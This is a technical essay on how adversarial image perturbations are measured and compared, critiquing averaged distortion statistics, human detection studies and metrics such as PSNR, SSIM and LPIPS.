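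The median and mean together also show how far away the outliers are. After 5,000 queries, half of Sign-OPT's images had an L2 distance of 0.298 or less. The overall mean was 1.352, so the other half must average at least 2 × 1.352 − 0.298 = 2.41. Dividing by 55.4, the square root of the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and multiplying by 255 to convert to steps gives an RMS of 1.4 steps for the median image and an average of at least 11 steps for the upper half. By 10,000 queries, most of this tail had gone. HopSkipJumpAttack has no comparable tail anywhere in the table, so its mean describes it fairly well.

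Ma and colleagues also plotted the distortion of 20 individual ImageNet photographs, taking every 50th from their set of 1,000. The plots show their two attacks and HopSkipJumpAttack on the same images, which is the right way to compare them. They conclude that their attacks are "uniformly better" across images. Twenty images are not quite enough to support that, because an attack that did worse on 10% of all images would still have a 12% chance of doing worse on none of the 20.

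Averages can also influence how attacks are designed. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write attack algorithms and an evolutionary search to keep those with the smallest average L2 distance. A search based on the average does not distinguish between improving typical images and improving the worst ones. In the example with five outliers, lowering the 95 small distortions from 0.005 to 0.004 reduces the mean as much as lowering the five large ones from 0.15 to 0.131. If every image must pass unnoticed, it would be better to minimise a high percentile.

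### Averaging ratios

Relative distortion adds another choice, because authors can average the ratios or divide one average by another. With aⱼ as the RMS of the perturbation for image j and bⱼ as the RMS of the original, the two results are

$$\text{mean of ratios}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\frac{a_j}{b_j}\qquad\qquad \text{ratio of means}=\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j b_j}$$

If a bright photograph with an RMS of 0.5 and a night scene with an RMS of 0.01 are both changed by 0.01, their relative distortions are 0.02 and 1. The mean of these ratios is 0.51, while the ratio of means is (0.01 + 0.01)/(0.5 + 0.01) = 0.039. A few dark images can dominate the mean of ratios because it weights all images equally, but they have little effect on the ratio of means, which weights each image's relative distortion by its RMS.

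Averaging the two SNRs in decibels gives a third result. The mean of 34 dB and 0 dB is 17 dB, which corresponds to a relative distortion of 0.14. This is the geometric mean of 0.02 and 1, because averaging the logarithms of two ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios and taking the square root. All three results could be reported as "average relative distortion".

A mean of ratios, as in *DeepFool*, is suited to measuring how much change each image withstands relative to its own strength. A ratio of means is better for comparing the total energy of the perturbations with that of the originals, if the RMS values are squared first. Only the separate values show that one of the two photographs has a perturbation as strong as the image itself.

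### Failed attacks

Attacks do not always succeed, and they tend to fail on the images that would have needed the largest changes. Leaving those images out lowers the average distortion.

An early attack on MNIST digits illustrates this. It turns pixels to full ink, two at a time, until the network gives a chosen wrong label or the attack has used up its allowance of about 14% of the pixels. The measure of distortion is the share of pixels changed. In 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded, and the average share of pixels changed was 4.44% over all attempts and 4.02% over the successes. The difference is small because so few attempts failed. (The two averages do not quite fit together. Even if every failure had used the full allowance, the average over all attempts would be only 4.32%.)

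A version of the same attack that removes ink instead of adding it succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts, but its average distortion over those successes was 3.62%, lower than for adding ink. Counting each failure as the maximum allowed distortion reverses the order, with averages of 7.4% for removing ink and 4.3% for adding it.

Changing 4% of the pixels can also distort an image more than the percentage suggests. If each of those pixels goes from blank to full ink, the RMS distortion is √0.04 = 0.2, almost as strong as the handwritten "1".

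Averaging distortion only over successes can even make an attack look worse when it is better on every image. Suppose attack A fools a model on 60 easy images with a distortion of 0.010 each and fails on 40 hard ones. Attack B fools it on all 100, with a distortion of 0.009 on each easy image and 0.05 on each hard one. The averages over successes are 0.010 for A and 0.025 for B, even though B needed less distortion on the easy images and also succeeded on the hard ones.

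Counting a failure as the full allowance, as above, makes the mean depend on a limit that the researchers chose. Recording it as "more than the attack was allowed" is more accurate, because that is all the failure shows. The mean is then unknown, but the median and other percentiles can still be calculated if enough attempts succeed. With a success rate of 64.7%, the median over all attempts is the 77th percentile of the successes. If fewer than half succeed, the median over all attempts is above the limit, and a paper can report that. A cumulative curve needs no adjustment for failures, because it plots successes as a share of all attempts and levels off at the success rate.

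Images that the model misclassified before the attack require no change, so including them as zeros lowers the average. If a model gets 20% of clean images wrong, the zeros reduce the mean distortion by a fifth, and the attack seems to need smaller changes only because the model is poor. Most authors exclude these images, as Ma and colleagues did. Anyone who excludes them should report how many.

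Some attacks are designed never to fail. The one that Ma and colleagues propose starts with an image that the model already misclassifies and keeps it misclassified, so its success rate is always 100%. Difficult images therefore appear as large distortions at the end of the query budget rather than as missing values. The mean distortion of such an attack is not comparable with a mean over only the successes of an attack that can fail.

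To compare two attacks fairly, researchers should run both on the same images, against the same model and, if the attacks need a target label, with the same targets. They can then report the difference in distortion for each image. An image on which only one attack succeeds still counts in that attack's favour, so researchers should also report how often this happens. Including only images on which both attacks succeed would leave mostly easy ones.

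### A check on published PSNR figures

When a paper gives both the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean PSNR, which restates that error in decibels, readers can estimate how much the images varied without seeing any of them. For N images with values from 0 to 255,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}_j}\;\ge\;10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{MSE}_j}$$

The left side is the mean PSNR, and the right side is the PSNR of the mean squared error. Averaging decibels amounts to taking the geometric mean of the squared errors, which is never larger than the ordinary mean. A smaller error means a higher PSNR, so the left side is never lower than the right. The two are equal only if every image has the same squared error, and the gap widens as the errors spread out.

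Liu and colleagues give both averages for every attack. The second and fourth columns of figures below are not theirs but simple arithmetic on their published values:

| Attack | Mean squared error | PSNR of that mean | Mean PSNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | 59.20 | 30.41 dB | 30.42 dB | 0.01 dB |
| PGD | 35.07 | 32.68 dB | 32.75 dB | 0.07 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 3.686 | 42.47 dB | 44.32 dB | 1.85 dB |
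| SmoothFool | 65.26 | 29.98 dB | 34.40 dB | 4.42 dB |
| DeepFool | 24.55 | 34.23 dB | 40.98 dB | 6.75 dB |

The gap is not negative in any of the 23 settings, so the two sets of averages are consistent. A negative gap larger than rounding error would mean that the authors had made a mistake or had used different images or peak values for the two averages.

The fast gradient sign method has almost no gap because it moves every value by the same 8 steps, so without clipping every image would have a squared error of 64. Even when the gap is zero, images can still differ in how easily they fool the model. When an attack uses a fixed amount of distortion, these differences show up in which images fool the model, which the table does not measure.

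DeepFool instead searches for the smallest change that works on each image, so its distortions vary. The 6.75 dB gap means that the ordinary mean of the squared errors is 4.7 times the geometric mean. The pooled RMS is 5.0 steps, while the mean PSNR corresponds to 2.3 steps.

SmoothFool, which filters its perturbations to make them smooth, shows how much the choice of average can matter. Of the nine attacks in the same table, it ranks worst by mean squared error but third best by mean PSNR, even though both measures contain the same information about any single image.

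The gap shows that the distortions vary, but not how they are distributed. DeepFool's two averages would fit either a set in which 95% of images changed by 2 steps and 5% by 20, or one in which half changed by 0.7 of a step and half by 7. If the individual PSNRs followed a bell curve with standard deviation s, the gap would be about 0.115 s². For DeepFool, this gives an s of about 7.7 dB, or a factor of 2.4 in RMS distortion.

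Pooling the datasets could also explain part of the gap. Each average covers 1,000 images from each of six datasets, ranging from traffic signs and house numbers to ImageNet photographs. If DeepFool changed every image in five datasets by 1.6 steps and every image in the sixth by 11.6, the table would contain the same two averages, even though distortion did not vary within any dataset. Distortion probably does differ between datasets, since relative distortion differed a hundredfold between digits and photographs in DeepFool's original results.

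Liu and colleagues conclude that the dataset is not a significant factor in the numerical results, based on a chart of scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The chart is weak evidence about squared error, because the averages for that measure run up to 4,225 and even the extreme split just described would cover only about 3% of the scale. The same split would cover about half of the PSNR scale and should be obvious there, unless they rescaled each dataset separately, which would remove differences in level between datasets. Without averages for each dataset, we cannot calculate how much of the 6.75 dB comes from pooling.

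Unchanged images may also contribute. Their PSNR is infinite, so software has to skip them or cap the value, as it does with unaltered segments of sound. If 5% of images were unchanged and the program recorded 100 dB for each, the mean PSNR would rise by about 3 dB. DeepFool leaves an image unchanged if the model already misclassifies it, so the mean also depends on how the software handles these images.

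Pooling is a bigger problem for another measure in the same tables. Liu and colleagues divide the L2 distance by the image size rather than its square root, so a change with the same RMS gets a value seven times as high in a 32×32-pixel image as in a 224×224 one. The average over all six datasets therefore mainly reflects the five with small images.

### Which images went in

An average also depends on the source images. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this with the 19,025 ImageNet validation photographs, 38% of the set, that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They built adversarial examples against one network and counted a success if the altered image also fooled another.

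To predict which images would be hard to attack, they divided the probability that a network gave to its second choice by the probability that it gave to its first. A low ratio means that the network was confident. For examples built on a large vision transformer and tested on AlexNet, the success rates and average L2 distances were as follows:

| Attack | Most confident tenth | All images | Least confident tenth |
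|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.7%, L2 of 9.76 | 34.2%, L2 of 7.52 | 88.2%, L2 of 5.70 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0%, no L2 | 12.5%, L2 of 2.69 | 62.4%, L2 of 2.23 |
| MI-FGSM | 80.6%, L2 of 27.1 | 94.2%, L2 of 19.8 | 98.9%, L2 of 10.7 |

MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that builds up momentum from step to step, succeeded on most images in both groups, and it needed 2.5 times as much distortion for the confident tenth. The L2 distances for PGD differ by a factor of only 1.7, but the figure for the confident tenth is based on about 17 images in every 1,000. The average for Carlini and Wagner's attack excludes the hardest images, so its low value of 2.69 is partly a result of the attack's low success rate.

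Random selection has a smaller effect. When Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images 10,000 times, the average L2 distance for MI-FGSM in this test ranged from 18.1 to 20.3. The difference of 2.2 (1.4 steps in RMS) is more than the maximum of 1.01 in the paper's summary. These are the extremes of 10,000 draws, so two papers that each drew 1,000 images at random would usually differ by much less, although papers that chose images in different ways could differ by far more.

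Ordinary selection rules can have this effect without anyone intending it. Requiring seven networks to agree removes many images near a class boundary, which need the smallest changes to alter their label. Even so, 9,615 of the remaining images, about half, changed label in at least one network after random noise or a uniform change in brightness of no more than 38 steps. A study that happens to sample many of these fragile images will report a low average distortion for almost any attack.

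Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out images at both ends of the confidence scale, which reduced the largest difference in average L2 from 1.01 to 0.71. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the trimmed average no longer covers the images that need the largest changes, which are the most likely to be noticed. They also published their statistics for every source image, which avoids this problem because other researchers can find the same photographs and see how far each one had to change.

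## Testing distortion against human observers

Only a test with people can show whether they notice a change of a given size. The result depends heavily on the test's design, so people can easily notice an alteration in one test and miss the same alteration in another.

### How to measure noticing

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues used three tests of whether people notice adversarial changes. Computer science students at three institutions gave 1,526 responses, containing 30,369 judgements, on a mix of clean images and images from 20 attacks. In one test, they saw an original image next to a second image and decided whether the two looked identical. In another, they marked single images as benign or suspicious, with three clean images from the same dataset for reference. The third test omitted the reference images.

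One attack, an Instagram colour filter, has the largest mean squared error of all 23 settings, equivalent to an RMS of 65 steps out of 255. Viewers flagged the filtered images 98.6% of the time when the original was shown alongside, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it. A side-by-side test suits claims about people who have the original, such as a dataset owner checking for tampering, while a single-image test suits claims about people who receive only the altered copy.

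Viewers also flag clean images, and the rate of these false alarms depends on the design too. If F is the false-alarm rate and viewers who miss a change respond as they would to a clean image, the share H of altered images that they flag is

$$H=p+(1-p)F\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{H-F}{1-F}$$

where p is the share of altered images in which they really see something wrong. The last column applies this formula to the published averages:

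| Test | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 75% |
| Alone, with clean examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Alone, without examples | 67.9% | 23.7% | 58% |

Viewers without examples flagged 5.7 percentage points more of the altered images than viewers with examples did. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people who don't know the dataset easily miss adversarial images. But the viewers without examples also flagged 11.2 points more of the clean images, so they were more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart.

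The false alarm rate also varies with the images. It stayed below 5.5% in every test with ImageNet photographs, but for MNIST-M, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds, viewers without examples flagged 48.8% of the clean images. A detection rate of 50% would therefore be strong evidence that viewers can see the changes in ImageNet photographs, but almost no evidence that they can see them in MNIST-M images.

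A forced-choice test reduces the influence of suspicion. The viewer sees an original and an altered copy in random order and has to pick the altered one. Someone who sees no difference still has to guess, so with m options the share of correct answers is p + (1 − p)/m. Researchers repeat the test at several sizes of change and plot the results as a response curve. Here is an invented example with two options:

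| RMS distortion, in steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 55% | 68% | 82% | 97% |
| Changes seen (p) | 0% | 10% | 36% | 64% | 94% |

With two options, researchers often set the threshold at 75% correct, where viewers see half of the changes. In this example, 75% is midway between the results for 4 and 8 steps, so interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the threshold at about 5.7 steps. This is the just noticeable difference for that criterion. Viewers still see changes slightly below it almost half the time, so such changes are far from imperceptible.

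Showing that hardly anyone sees a change takes many more trials than finding the threshold. If viewers give 55 correct answers in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%, so they might see none of the changes or as many as 30% of them. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take about 2,400 independent trials.

Viewing time differs greatly between studies. The median student spent about 4.6 seconds on each pair in the side-by-side test (91 seconds for 20 pairs) and 3.3 seconds on each image in the test with clean examples. Someone who studied each pair for a minute might notice more changes. Display size also matters. Liu and colleagues enlarged their small images fourfold in each direction, so each altered pixel covered 16 pixels on the screen.

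Studies that use online panels need to check that participants are paying attention. Liu and colleagues first ran 200 questionnaires on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and included identical pairs and pairs of completely different images. Workers called both kinds "different" about half the time, so they were answering almost at random. Without those control pairs, a detection rate near 50% could have been mistaken for evidence that the attack was hard to see.

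### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Many attack papers treat a distance limit as a stand-in for looking alike. If D is the distance and ε the limit, this assumes two things:

$$x'\text{ looks like }x\;\Rightarrow\;D(x,x')\le\varepsilon\qquad\qquad D(x,x')\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;x'\text{ looks like }x$$

The two statements make a small distance necessary (left) and sufficient (right) for two inputs to look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that both are false.

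Slight shifts and rotations show that an image can look much the same after a change with a large RMS distortion. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from earlier work, a dog that a network labels a cat after such a change and a horse that it labels a truck. The animals still look much the same, but the change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, which is an RMS distortion of 0.29, or 73 steps. An attacker who searches only within a small distance will miss such images, and a defender who trains a network only on small distances will leave it vulnerable to them.

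To refute the right-hand statement, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States. Each participant saw 25 images and chose the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. The studies limited L0 distance (the number of pixels changed), L2 distance and L-infinity distance. These are the shares of correct labels:

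| Limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST: 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the deceptive digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, a program used the image-comparison score SSIM to make one set of altered images more similar to the originals and the other set less similar.

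Images at the same distance can thus differ enough for people to name different objects. But the limits were high. An L2 distance of 6 is an RMS of 28 steps for these images, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, about three times the common limit of 8 steps on the change to any one value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits.

The studies also measured whether participants could label the images correctly, not whether they noticed the changes. At an L2 distance of 6, participants correctly labelled 89% of the images that fooled the network, and Sharif and colleagues concluded that 6 was a reasonable bound. But the participants might have seen the noise in every image. Sharif and colleagues discuss this limitation and suggest that future work also test whether people can tell adversarial images from ordinary ones.

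*Hide and Seek* tests this at a smaller budget, using students' judgements. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 8 steps for attacks that needed one. Students comparing the images side by side flagged 62.0% of those from noise-based attacks, against a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Keeping a change within 8 steps therefore does not ensure that it goes unnoticed, even if it is small enough to preserve the label.

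In the same study, the WaNet attack was harder to notice than its distortion suggests. WaNet warps the image slightly, while Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change in pixel values. WaNet's mean squared error corresponds to an RMS of 6.8 steps, compared with 1.9 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but viewers who saw the images side by side flagged WaNet only slightly more often (28.5% against 23.3%).

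### Texture, smoothness and location

A change is harder to see where the image already varies, an effect that researchers call masking, as they do with sound. In a photograph of a lawn under a clear sky, the local standard deviation might be 30 steps in the grass and 1 step in the sky. Noise with an RMS of 4 steps produces the same RMS distortion in both regions, but it is small compared with the variation in the grass and four times as strong as the variation in the sky.

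Consistent with masking, Liu and colleagues found that noise-based attacks were harder to notice on ImageNet photographs with complex content, while viewers flagged most attacks at a high rate on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds. The datasets also differ in image size and quality, so texture may not explain the whole difference. Small patches were also harder to notice in the larger images, where they cover less of the image.

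Some attacks are designed to exploit masking. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) rank pixels by how strongly they affect a second network trained to resist adversarial examples, and change the highest-ranked pixels first. They expect such a network to direct the changes towards edges and textures instead of smooth backgrounds. This is plausible, but the researchers judge visibility by two automatic scores instead of asking viewers.

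The smoothness of a change affects how visible it is, independently of the image's texture. If an attacker adds 8 steps to the black squares of a one-pixel checkerboard and subtracts 8 from the white ones, the difference between neighbouring pixels changes by 16 steps. A slow wave that rises and falls once across 224 pixels, with a peak of 11.3 steps, has the same RMS of 8 but changes that difference by less than a third of a step. On a plain wall, the checkerboard would look like fine grain and the wave like gentle shading. From far enough away, though, the grain blurs into the wall and the shading may be easier to see.

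*Smooth adversarial examples* (2020) uses this idea in a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The perturbation has to be smooth where the original image is smooth and may vary where the image varies. In one figure, the modified attack produces more distortion than the original attack, but the caption calls its perturbation "totally invisible, even when magnified". That description is the paper's own, and the caption doesn't report a test with viewers. The paper also shows a photograph with flat stripes that needed some of the strongest distortion, because flat areas left the attack fewer ways to change the image smoothly.

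The location of the changed pixels can matter more than their number. In the MNIST study by Sharif and colleagues, the attack on the network changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, and people read 97% of the digits correctly. A team member using a photo editor changed slightly fewer, 4.48%, or about 35 pixels, and people read only 3% correctly. A few dozen dark pixels placed across the gap in a "3" can turn it into an "8", while the same number scattered over the image look like dirt.

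### Enlarging a change until people see it

If a distance measure matched human vision, people would start to notice every kind of change to a given image at the same distance. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, tested this prediction directly. They fixed a pattern of change v, called a direction, and let participants increase its strength a with the arrow keys. The screen showed

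$$x(a)=x_0+a\,v$$

with the values rounded and kept between 0 and 255. Participants submitted the first image that looked different from the original x₀, and could step back to check.

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 values, and ten directions for each photograph. Eight directions were simple patterns, ranging from a change to one red value to a change to every value in the image. The other two came from adversarial attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

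People noticed the fast gradient sign method's change to the panda image when the largest pixel change reached 4 steps. They did not notice a change to a small rectangle in the centre of the cat image until it reached 35 steps, although the classifier already labelled the cat a lynx at 20. A limit of 8 steps on the largest pixel change would therefore allow a change to the panda that people notice and rule out a change to the cat that many would miss.

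RMS distortion reverses the order of these two changes. The rectangle contains only 96 pixels, so a change of 35 steps there has an RMS of 1.1 over the whole image. The change to the panda has an RMS of about 4, if it moved nearly every value by the same amount. The change to the cat is therefore almost nine times as large as the change to the panda in L-infinity distance, but less than a third as large in RMS.

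In the macaw photograph, people typically noticed PGD's change at an L2 distance of 1,049 and the change to every value at 4,402. Dividing by 518, the square root of the number of values, gives RMS distortions of 2.0 and 8.5 steps, so people tolerated about four times as much of the change to every value. That change raised the dark values and lowered the bright ones, which reduced the contrast without adding any grain.

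To summarise the mismatch, Sen and colleagues divided the largest threshold distance by the smallest:

$$\hat\kappa(d)=\frac{\max_v d\big(x(a_v),x_0\big)}{\min_v d\big(x(a_v),x_0\big)}$$

Here a_v is the strength at which people noticed direction v. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. For L2 distance the ratios were 143 for the panda, 96 for the macaw and 90 for the cat. For L-infinity distance they were all about 14. RMS distortion has the same ratios as L2 because all the images have the same number of values. Testing more directions could only raise these ratios.

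The highest ratios depend on extreme cases. For the macaw, the figures imply a smallest threshold of 46, which a 46-step change to a single red value would give. Participants gave up in about half of the trials with single-value changes because they saw nothing even at the maximum of 128 steps, and the medians exclude these trials. Including these trials and using the first quartile instead of the median gives ratios of 46 to 163 for L2. Without the single-value changes, the ratio for the macaw would be much lower, but the two changes in the previous comparison would still keep it above 4.

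Sharif and colleagues suggested setting a separate threshold for each image. The results for the macaw show that this would not be enough, because the threshold also depends on the kind of change. A limit that excluded every change people noticed would have to be below an RMS of 0.09 steps, about a hundredth of the RMS of the contrast reduction they missed.

The thresholds are approximate. They are medians, so about half of the participants who noticed a change did so at or below the stated strength. Sen and colleagues started with 68 participants and kept 42, after excluding anyone who failed one of four trials in which an obvious change appeared at a known point. The image changed in every trial, so the study has no false-alarm rate. Participants also knew that each key press was meant to strengthen the change, and stepping back and forth between images makes small differences easier to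 see. Someone who saw one of the images in ordinary use would probably need a larger change to notice it.

### Ranking attacks by distortion

Distance measures may still help to rank attacks, even without a common threshold. Liu and colleagues compared their measures with the detection rates from all three tests. These are the rank correlations:

| Measure | Beside the original | Alone, with examples | Alone, no examples |
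|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared error | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The values for PSNR are negative because a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Mean squared error and PSNR both express the RMS distortion of a single image in another form, so RMS distortion should rank attacks about as well as they do.

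The correlations are strongest when viewers have the original, which makes sense because distance also compares the altered image with the original. A viewer who sees only the altered copy can judge whether it looks natural, but not how much it has changed. The colour filter changes the image by an RMS of 65 steps, yet still produces a picture that someone might post online. A square patch from another attack has an RMS of only 31 steps, but viewers who saw it with clean examples flagged it 99.1% of the time.

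Distortion predicts what people notice better within one family of attacks. Among attacks that spread noise over the whole image, the correlation for L2 distance was 0.75 with clean examples included and 0.70 without them, and for PSNR it was −0.80 and −0.75. Using RMS distortion to predict which of two attacks people will notice more often is most reasonable when both are of this kind.

L-infinity distance had almost no correlation with detection in this family (0.05 and 0.04), probably mainly because many of these attacks had the same budget, so their largest changes hardly differed. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack had greater largest changes than the fast gradient sign method and PGD but less distortion overall, which would weaken the correlation further.

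Even if average distortion and average detection have a correlation of 0.8, distortion may be a poor predictor of whether viewers will detect the change to a single image. Averaging removes much of the variation between images and viewers, which tends to raise correlations. This may partly explain why the correlations here are so much higher than the 0.18 between SNR and listeners' ratings of individual music clips. A correlation also can't be used to set a cut-off, since it would stay the same if viewers flagged every attack half as often.

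### The M-Attack-V2 studies

A recent attack on models that handle both images and text comes with two small tests of visibility. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, call the attack M-Attack-V2. In their first test, participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. The correction for false alarms is again simple arithmetic on the published rates:

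| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 42% | 2% | 41% |
| 8 steps | 27.4% | 6.9% | 22% |

Halving the budget roughly halved the corrected rate, but neither budget made the changes imperceptible. The result at 16 also shows how much the criterion matters. The election security experts called changes of 16/255 "imperceivable" by majority vote, which a change can pass even when 42% of viewers flag it.

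At a budget of 8, students in *Hide and Seek* flagged 49.4% of the images from noise-based attacks when they had clean examples, with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. The gap of 37 percentage points is nearly twice the 20.5 points for M-Attack-V2. This does not show that M-Attack-V2 is subtler, because most of the students' images were tiny pictures enlarged for the screen, many with plain backgrounds.

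Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over "10 distinct user groups" but did not state how many people were in each. The groups probably had several members each, because the standard deviation between them was only 1.7 percentage points at a budget of 16. If each group had been one person judging 25 altered images, every result would have been a multiple of 4%, and ten such results with a mean of 42% would have a standard deviation of at least about 2 points. The 25 altered images are also a small sample of the photographs an attacker might use.

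In the second test, ten participants each saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% each from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2.

These percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. Each participant had to select half of the images, so the four percentages must average 50% whether the changes are glaring or invisible. If Zhao and colleagues had replaced AnyAttack with a subtler attack, participants would have had to select more images from the other three, even though those images were the same. The test also included no clean images, so it can't have a false-alarm rate.

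The result is useful as a ranking because all four attacks had the same L-infinity limit. The paper's average L2 figures, which are consistent with RMS distortion on a scale from 0 to 1, convert to about 15 steps for both AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, 11 for M-Attack-V2 and 9 for M-Attack. People most often selected the two attacks with the most distortion, but they selected AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA even though AnyAttack had slightly less distortion.

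Zhao and colleagues also conclude that M-Attack-V2's changes were as perceptible as M-Attack's despite the extra distortion, but the panel was too small to establish this. Each rate is based on 100 selections by ten people, so a true difference of about 13 percentage points could have gone undetected even if the selections were independent.

### Distance budgets as test conditions

Researchers who use distance budgets can reply that a budget does not have to model human vision to be a useful test condition. Sen and colleagues say that many researchers in the field readily admit that their distance measures are more of a "mathematical convenience".

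A program can keep a change within an L-infinity budget of 8 by replacing any pixel change above 8 with 8 and any below −8 with −8. The rule is the same for every image and laboratory, takes little computation, and doesn't depend on a panel of observers that nobody can reassemble. Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with six other black-box attacks (attacks that don't use the target's internal workings) at a limit of 4/255. With a shared limit, an attack can't gain an advantage by making larger changes to individual pixels.

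A failure within a budget is also informative whether or not people can see the change. If a network stops recognising a dog after a change of 4 steps per value, it has a weakness, even if a viewer notices faint grain in the picture. A defence that withstands every change within the budget is robust in a clearly defined sense, which does not cover rotations or colour filters.

This defence of budgets is sound, but the changes a budget allows must still preserve the correct label. Sharif and colleagues found images within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 that people labelled correctly only 36% of the time. A test that requires the network to keep the original label for such images would penalise it for answering as people do, and training on them with their original labels could teach it wrong answers. Labelling studies are the right way to check for this problem, and they can justify a budget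 even if viewers see the change.

Attacks with equal budgets can also differ in visibility, as the range from about 30% to 84% in the second M-Attack-V2 test shows. Comparing attacks at the same budget can therefore show which one fools the network more often, but showing that one is harder to notice requires a separate test with human viewers.

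## Adding perceptual measures and everyday reference changes

Tests with viewers are slow and expensive, so many papers report a computed score as a substitute. The two most common for images are SSIM and LPIPS. Like RMS distortion, both compare an original with an altered copy and return one number. SSIM is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge, while LPIPS is 0 for identical images and rises.

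### SSIM: brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows

Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published SSIM, short for structural similarity, in 2004. It compares the two images one small window at a time. In each window, a program computes the mean brightness of the original and the altered copy (μₓ and μᵧ), their variances (σₓ² and σᵧ²) and their covariance σₓᵧ, which is high if the same pixels are brighter than average in both. The score for the window is

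$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The first fraction compares mean brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern together, and neither can exceed 1. The constants keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The program then slides the window across the image and averages the scores.

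For example, a window of four pixels with faint stripes might have the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.01. In each row below, every pixel is changed by 0.1, so the RMS distortion is always 0.1.

| Altered window | Brightness fraction | Contrast and pattern fraction | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 (brighter) | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 (stronger stripes) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
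| 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 (another pattern added) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (stripes erased) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the altered window has no variance and no covariance with the original, so the second fraction is 0.0009/0.0109, or 0.08.

SSIM also partly accounts for masking. In the earlier example of noise with an RMS of 4 steps over a lawn and a clear sky, SSIM is 0.99 in the grass and 0.79 in the sky if the noise is unrelated to the image. The sky's score depends heavily on the second constant, which programs calculate from the range of the pixel values. With the mistaken range of 2 that the scikit-image developers warn about, the score would be 0.94.

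SSIM can fall sharply when a pattern shifts slightly. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, which looks like the same texture but has an SSIM of −0.91. The score also doesn't depend on viewing distance. From far enough away, one-pixel stripes blur into an even grey and nobody would notice their removal, but the SSIM would still be 0.08. Some programs convert images to greyscale first, so a change of hue that preserves brightness scores a perfect 1. And because the score is an average over windows, it can hide a small, badly damaged patch, as RMS distortion can.

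### LPIPS: distance between feature maps

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS measures the distance between two images using the feature maps of an image classifier instead of pixels.

A program puts both images through the same network, such as AlexNet, and saves the feature maps of several layers. At each position in a map, the channels form a list of values, which the program divides by its Euclidean length. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a fixed weight, and adds up the squares. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and adds the layers together:

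$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_p\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y_{l,p}-\hat y'_{l,p})\right\|_2^2$$

Here ŷ and ŷ′ are the scaled lists for the original and the altered image at position p of layer l, P_l is the number of positions, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value.

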